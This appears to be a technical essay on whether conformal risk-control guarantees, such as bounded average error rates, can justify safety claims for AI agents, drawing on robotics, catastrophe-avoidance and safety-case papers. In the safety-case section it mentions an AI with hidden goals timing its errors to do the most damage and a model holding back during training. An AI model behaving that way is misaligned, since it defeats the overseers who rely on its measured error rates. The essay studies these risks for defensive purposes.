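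The method also assumes that situations keep coming from the same distribution and that the world responds to each action as before. It therefore covers changes in how the assistant handles requests, but not changes in the requests users send in response. If the assistant starts to send more emails without asking, users may write more detailed instructions or stop giving it sensitive emails, so the old cases no longer represent the new ones. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts with conformal martingales and recalibrating when necessary. An operator could also raise the cap gradually and collect fresh cases after each increase, as performative risk control does with thresholds, but neither paper proves a guarantee for that combination.

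## Whether a long-run average can support a safety claim

Suppose an operator has dealt with missing labels, model updates and users who adapt, and an agent's average error rate stays at its 1% target. The theorem about the average is not enough on its own to justify telling customers or a regulator that the agent is safe.

### The argument and its premises

To get from the average to safety, the operator needs five premises:

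1. The operator eventually sees the outcome of every action and judges it correctly.
2. The errors that the method counts correspond to harm.
3. Harms add up, and no single harm exceeds a known limit.
4. The deployment lasts long enough for the bound on the average to become tight.
5. Deferring to a human or a fallback is safe.

If all five hold, the average harm per action stays near its target.

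The theorem guarantees that the average error rate stays near its target on any sequence of cases, and it gives the number of cases needed for a bound of a given tightness. Whether the deployment will last that long depends on the deployment itself, as do the other four premises, so an operator has to establish them by looking at what the agent can do and who checks its work.

An agent that sorts email into folders may misplace a message, but its user can move it back. Another agent runs a company's servers and accounts, so it can delete data and transfer money. If each takes 10,000 actions a day with a 1% target error rate, the guarantee allows each to make 100 errors a day.

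### Controlling the loss of decisions directly

Conformal decision theory supports the argument better than prediction sets do, because it narrows the gap in premise 2. A prediction set can miss the truth without affecting what the agent does. For example, a robot that mispredicts a pedestrian on the far side of a square has made a conformal error but can carry on safely. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) skip prediction sets and control the loss from each decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

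A control variable, lambda, sets how boldly the agent acts. After each decision, it changes by

new lambda = old lambda + eta × (epsilon − loss),

where epsilon is the target average loss and eta is the step size. This is the adaptive update again, applied to decisions.

The method has to assume that sufficiently cautious settings keep the average loss low. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decision rules eventually safe if there is a setting, lambda_safe, and a number of steps, K, such that whenever lambda stays at or below lambda_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most epsilon, whatever happens. For prediction sets, K is 1, because a set containing every possible answer can't miss the true one. A vehicle needs a larger K because it takes time to brake.

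Under this assumption, the average loss after t decisions is at most

epsilon + ((lambda₁ − lambda_safe)/eta + K)/t.

As in the original proof, the total loss above target equals the drop in lambda divided by eta. Lambda can't fall further below lambda_safe than it can drop in K steps. To do so, it would have to stay in the safe range for K steps, but the average loss over those steps is at most epsilon, so lambda would end them no lower than it began.

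The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It is also one-sided, so an agent that is too cautious doesn't violate it, whereas the original guarantee for adaptive conformal inference requires a system to make some errors.

The method is well suited to a simulated factory robot that picks items from a conveyor belt. The controller sets the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the robot picked about as many items as one whose controller was given the ideal speed in advance. The average is the right measure here because a failed grasp has minor consequences and doesn't affect the next one.

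### Good average distances and collisions

The same paper also tests a robot crossing a busy square, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The controller adjusts how strongly the robot avoids people, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
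| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Most cautious | none | never arrives | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Every planner met the 2-metre target, even the one that ignored people, so the average can't be used here to tell whether the robot hits someone. A step size large enough for the robot to react in time prevented collisions, but the theorem doesn't specify that step size. The evidence for any particular value is limited, since all the runs use one video with the same start and goal.

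The robot with adaptive prediction sets collided at all three step sizes tested. One reason was that its sets sometimes adapted too slowly. They also sometimes became so large that no free path remained, so the robot stood still, which was its version of deferral, and pedestrians walked into it.

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, combine the controller with control barrier functions, which are constraints that keep a robot out of unsafe states as long as it satisfies them at every moment. The robot only has predictions of where others will move, so the controller tightens or loosens the constraint according to past prediction errors. The theorem bounds the average gap between the predicted constraint and the true one, but a collision can result from one brief lapse that barely changes the average over a long drive. Huriot and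 Sibai also have to assume a limit on the prediction errors so that some setting is cautious enough.

The problem is worse when an error ends the run. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, simulate a car on a highway, and each drive stops at the first collision or after 40 seconds. Their system forecasts the distance to the nearest car, adds a conformal allowance for error, and switches to a cautious driving policy when the adjusted forecast looks dangerous. When the researchers raised the top speed from 30 to 50 metres per second, outside the training range, drives lasted 13.3 seconds on average under the fast policy and 34.9 seconds under the switching policy. Some drives under the switching policy still ended in a collision, since their average was below 40 seconds.

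The guarantee for this system covers the error rate of the distance forecasts. With a fixed step of a tenth of the highest possible score, the error rate over W steps can exceed its target by up to 11/W. This excess takes 110 steps to shrink to ten percentage points, and the car could crash before then.

### The premises for an email sorter and an operations agent

The email sorter comes close to satisfying all five premises. Its user sees many of the mistakes, though not those in folders that nobody opens. A misplaced message usually loses the user a minute, and these losses add up. The deployment is also long enough. With a working rate that starts at 1% and a step size of 0.005, the adaptive update allows at most three errors above the target, counted from the start of deployment, so the limit for the first day is 103. An unsorted message stays in the inbox.

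Premise 2 is the weakest for this agent, because a misfiled newsletter and a misfiled court summons each count as one error. The operator could give the two errors different losses, as conformal decision theory allows, or have the agent always leave legal mail in the inbox.

The operations agent fails in more places. It might delete a backup that nobody needs until a disk breaks eight months later. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a system can check its forecasts against the truth after a limited time. That is reasonable for a walking robot, which soon detects what the ground is like. But after the backup is deleted, an update that treats the absence of a reported problem as success would keep lowering the threshold for eight months.

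Counting money instead of errors repairs premise 2 but exposes a problem with premise 4. Suppose the agent can transfer up to $50,000 at a time, and the operator accepts an average loss of $5 per action. On the 0-to-1 scale, epsilon is 0.0001. If lambda starts 0.1 above its safe setting, with a step size of 0.005 and a K of 1, the bound allows a total loss above target of 0.1/0.005 + 1 = 21 units. Each unit is $50,000, so the total is $1.05 million. Spread over a year of 3.65 million actions, that adds only 29 cents per action to the $5 target, even though losing that much in the first week could bankrupt a small company.

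Harms to the company don't simply add up either. The company can survive losing a database or its backup, but it may not survive losing both. An error can also keep causing losses after the agent has become cautious. If the company can't process orders without the database, the losses don't come back down even if the agent defers every later action. No setting of lambda is then eventually safe, so the theorem no longer applies.

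Deferral may also cause harm. If the agent is unsure whether to isolate a server during an attack and asks an engineer who is asleep, the attack can continue until morning. An operator would need a fallback that is safe in that situation, but for some decisions both acting and waiting carry a serious risk.

### When the total matters instead of the average

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that the average is the wrong quantity when errors are irreparable. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average regret per step to go to zero. This allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rarer, which implicitly assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. In the paper's model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe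 is the product of these probabilities.

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls quickly over many actions. Suppose one in 1,000 of the operations agent's errors is irreparable. At an error rate of 1%, each action then has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. After a month of 300,000 actions, the chance that none has occurred is 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%, even though the agent has met its error target throughout.

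If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, it has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe only if at most one in about 360 million actions causes one. Showing this by observation with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 billion independent actions without a catastrophe, or about 300 years of operation. Calibration data can't support such a claim, whichever conformal method the operator uses.

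Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They show that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They then assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that is learnable in the standard sense, and that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of cases on which it asks both go to zero as the horizon grows.

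The agent in this model never observes the quantity it is supposed to control, the probability of a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also points out that people observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. The agent therefore can't use an update that loosens the threshold after each success. Instead, it acts alone in situations close to ones it has asked about, and otherwise asks. This replaces the long-run average with a more suitable quantity, but how similar the situations are again depends on the deployment, and the agent inherits any risks the mentor takes.

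### What stronger guarantees add

Other researchers keep the statistical approach but strengthen the guarantee, for example with a hard cap on errors that holds at every moment instead of only in the long run. A 1% cap still allows the operations agent 100 errors on its first day, and it can't reverse actions already taken, only block new ones.

#### A bound that survives repeated recalibration

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, report a 48% chance that an ordinary threshold, set with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, has a true error rate above the target. A safety margin can guard against this for a single threshold. But if an operator recalculates the threshold whenever new labels arrive, each recalculation is another chance to exceed the target, and with the usual margins the error rate will do so infinitely often.

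Anytime-valid risk control requires that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the true error rate is at most alpha for *every* threshold in the sequence. Hultberg and colleagues achieve this by aiming for alpha minus a margin. For n calibration cases and an alpha of at most one half, the margin is

1.44 × √(alpha × (1 − alpha) × h/n),

where h depends on delta and grows extremely slowly with n. They prove that any fixed schedule of margins that shrinks faster must eventually fail. With an alpha of 1% and a delta of 10%, the formula gives these values:

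| Calibration cases | Error rate to aim for |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 575 | None low enough, so every set is full |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.65% |
| 100,000 | 0.88% |

With 1,000 cases, the threshold can't allow even one error in the calibration data.

This guarantee improves on a long-run average because it concerns the chance of error on the next case, so a long period without errors doesn't permit a run of errors later. It requires that the cases be independent draws from one distribution, or that the operator know the exact likelihood ratios after a shift. Hultberg and colleagues leave incorrect weights and model updates to future work. The guarantee also treats all errors alike unless the operator includes their severity in the loss.

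#### A running limit on released answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) starts with a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. Under a contract, at most 5% of the released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The limit applies to this hospital at all times, so a good average next quarter can't make up for a cluster of failures this week.

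Their method uses the same kind of betting as the tests for harmful change, with a separate bet on each of 15 candidate thresholds. Here the wealth grows when answers that meet the threshold pass the check, so high wealth is evidence that the threshold is safe. With a 5% target and the largest bet allowed, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.03 and a failure halves it. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has reached the required wealth, and releases nothing if none has. The automatic check has to run on withheld answers too, because the system releases nothing at first and would otherwise have no results to bet on.

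The method kept the error rate among released answers within the limit in all 480 test streams, which were built from eight sets of specialist questions, and it released about half of the answers on average. In a harder test, the researchers reordered questions to mislead the methods. Their method stayed within the limit in all 160 streams, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 135. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adaptive conformal inference, which was not designed to limit this error rate. The new method also released no answers in nine of the test's 16 settings, which contradicts the paper's claim that it remains useful in every one.

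The theorem is also weaker than the experiments suggest. It allows the error rate among released answers to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number released. The paper doesn't give the constants. If the main constant were 1, and the bound had to hold with 90% probability, the allowance would be about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2.3 after 10,000. The allowance is largest at the start of a deployment, when a cluster of failures would do the hospital the most harm.

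The guarantee covers only what the automatic check can detect. An answer with a correct dosage for the wrong patient could pass the check. For the operations agent, the check would have to recognise a harmful deletion, and if it could do that reliably, it should run before the deletion rather than after.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) examines what a certificate for automated security decisions establishes. It pairs a limit on risk with the rate at which the system acts, which rules out systems that are safe only because they do nothing.

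#### Calibrating on whole runs

An agent that takes many steps can have a low error rate per step and still fail often. If it errs on 1% of steps and each run has 50 steps, the share of runs containing an error can be anywhere from 1%, if every step is wrong in the runs that have errors, to 50%, if no run has more than one error. If errors are independent, the share is 39%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured real agent runs of up to 50 steps and found that errors within a run are correlated, so the operator can't calculate the chance of an error-free run by multiplying the per-step success rates. They also found that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only in the late stages.

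*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore treats a whole run as one case, as the household robot's designers did. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the run's score is 1 minus the product of (1 − step score) over all steps. Steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.32. The system accepts a run if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by asking a human. If complete runs are exchangeable, the share of all runs that are both accepted and fail is at most alpha, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

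Looking only at final answers misses part of this risk:

share of accepted failures = those with a visibly wrong answer + those with an acceptable answer but a hidden earlier failure.

The operations agent might correctly report that it freed 200 gigabytes, even though it did so by deleting the wrong folder. If 3% of runs are accepted with a failure that is visible in the final report and another 6% with one that is hidden, checking final reports finds a third of the accepted failures.

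The main test used an agent that retrieves Wikipedia passages and sometimes calls a counting tool. After the researchers made retrieval and tool use harder, 35.5% of runs were accepted but failed when only final answers were used for calibration, against a target of 8%. ToolChain-CRC reduced this to 5.5%, mainly by stopping the agent, and intervened in 86.4% of runs. If the reported risk follows the paper's own definition, about 40% of the remaining 13.6% of runs, which it accepted, were failures (5.5/13.6). Retrieval failed in 91% of tasks and the agent was a scripted program, so the result is weak evidence of how often a capable language model would need intervention.

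When the runs have shifted from the calibration data, the guarantee also needs a term for the size of the shift. In one audit, Opoku and Banahene estimated this term and the sampling error together at 67.5 percentage points. They present the figure as a warning to collect new runs or defer more. That is sensible, because adding it to 8% gives a bound of 75.5%, which certifies very little.

### Error rates in safety cases

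A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how an average error rate could fit into one. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work. Developers train it through debates between two AI systems, with a judge rewarding the winner, and keep training it during deployment. The case rests on four claims:

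1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit during deployment.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Conformal methods could at most help with the third claim. The fourth claim is about the setting and relies on an idea from Paul Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

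Buhl and colleagues express this as a product. If rho is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next correction, rho × k must be small compared with everything at stake. The operations agent can transfer up to $50,000 per decision and makes 10,000 decisions between daily corrections, so its product is $500 million. For the email sorter, where each mistake wastes a minute, the product over 10,000 decisions is 167 hours.

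They also ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome, and assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. A system with hidden goals might save its errors for the moments when they do the most damage, so the operator can't count on errors being random. The long-run average works out to 100 bad actions a day, but after about two error-free days, the adaptive update with a step size of 0.005 allows up to 301 in one day. The safety case has to show that 301 errors chosen to do the most damage would be tolerable.

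In the sketch, the developers limit the damage by other means. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the developers then reset everything. They use its final report only if it passes repeated debates about whether it is true. But Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to show that a model isn't holding back during training. In a high-stakes setting, retraining after an error comes too late, so the third claim fails along with the fourth.

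The disagreement about averages is therefore largely about the setting. Plaut and colleagues are right that an average can't bound the risk of an irreparable error, but the safety case sketch uses the average only after arguing that no small group of errors is irreparable. That argument is easy to make for the email sorter, so a measured error rate can provide much of the evidence for its safety.

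The operator of the second agent can make the argument easier by changing what the agent can do. If transfers above $50 need a human signature and someone reviews the agent's actions every hour, the product of rho and k for transfers falls from $500 million to about $21,000. If deleted files stay recoverable for longer than it takes to notice a mistake, most deletions become reversible too. A bound on the average error rate then helps the operator predict how many files someone will have to restore.
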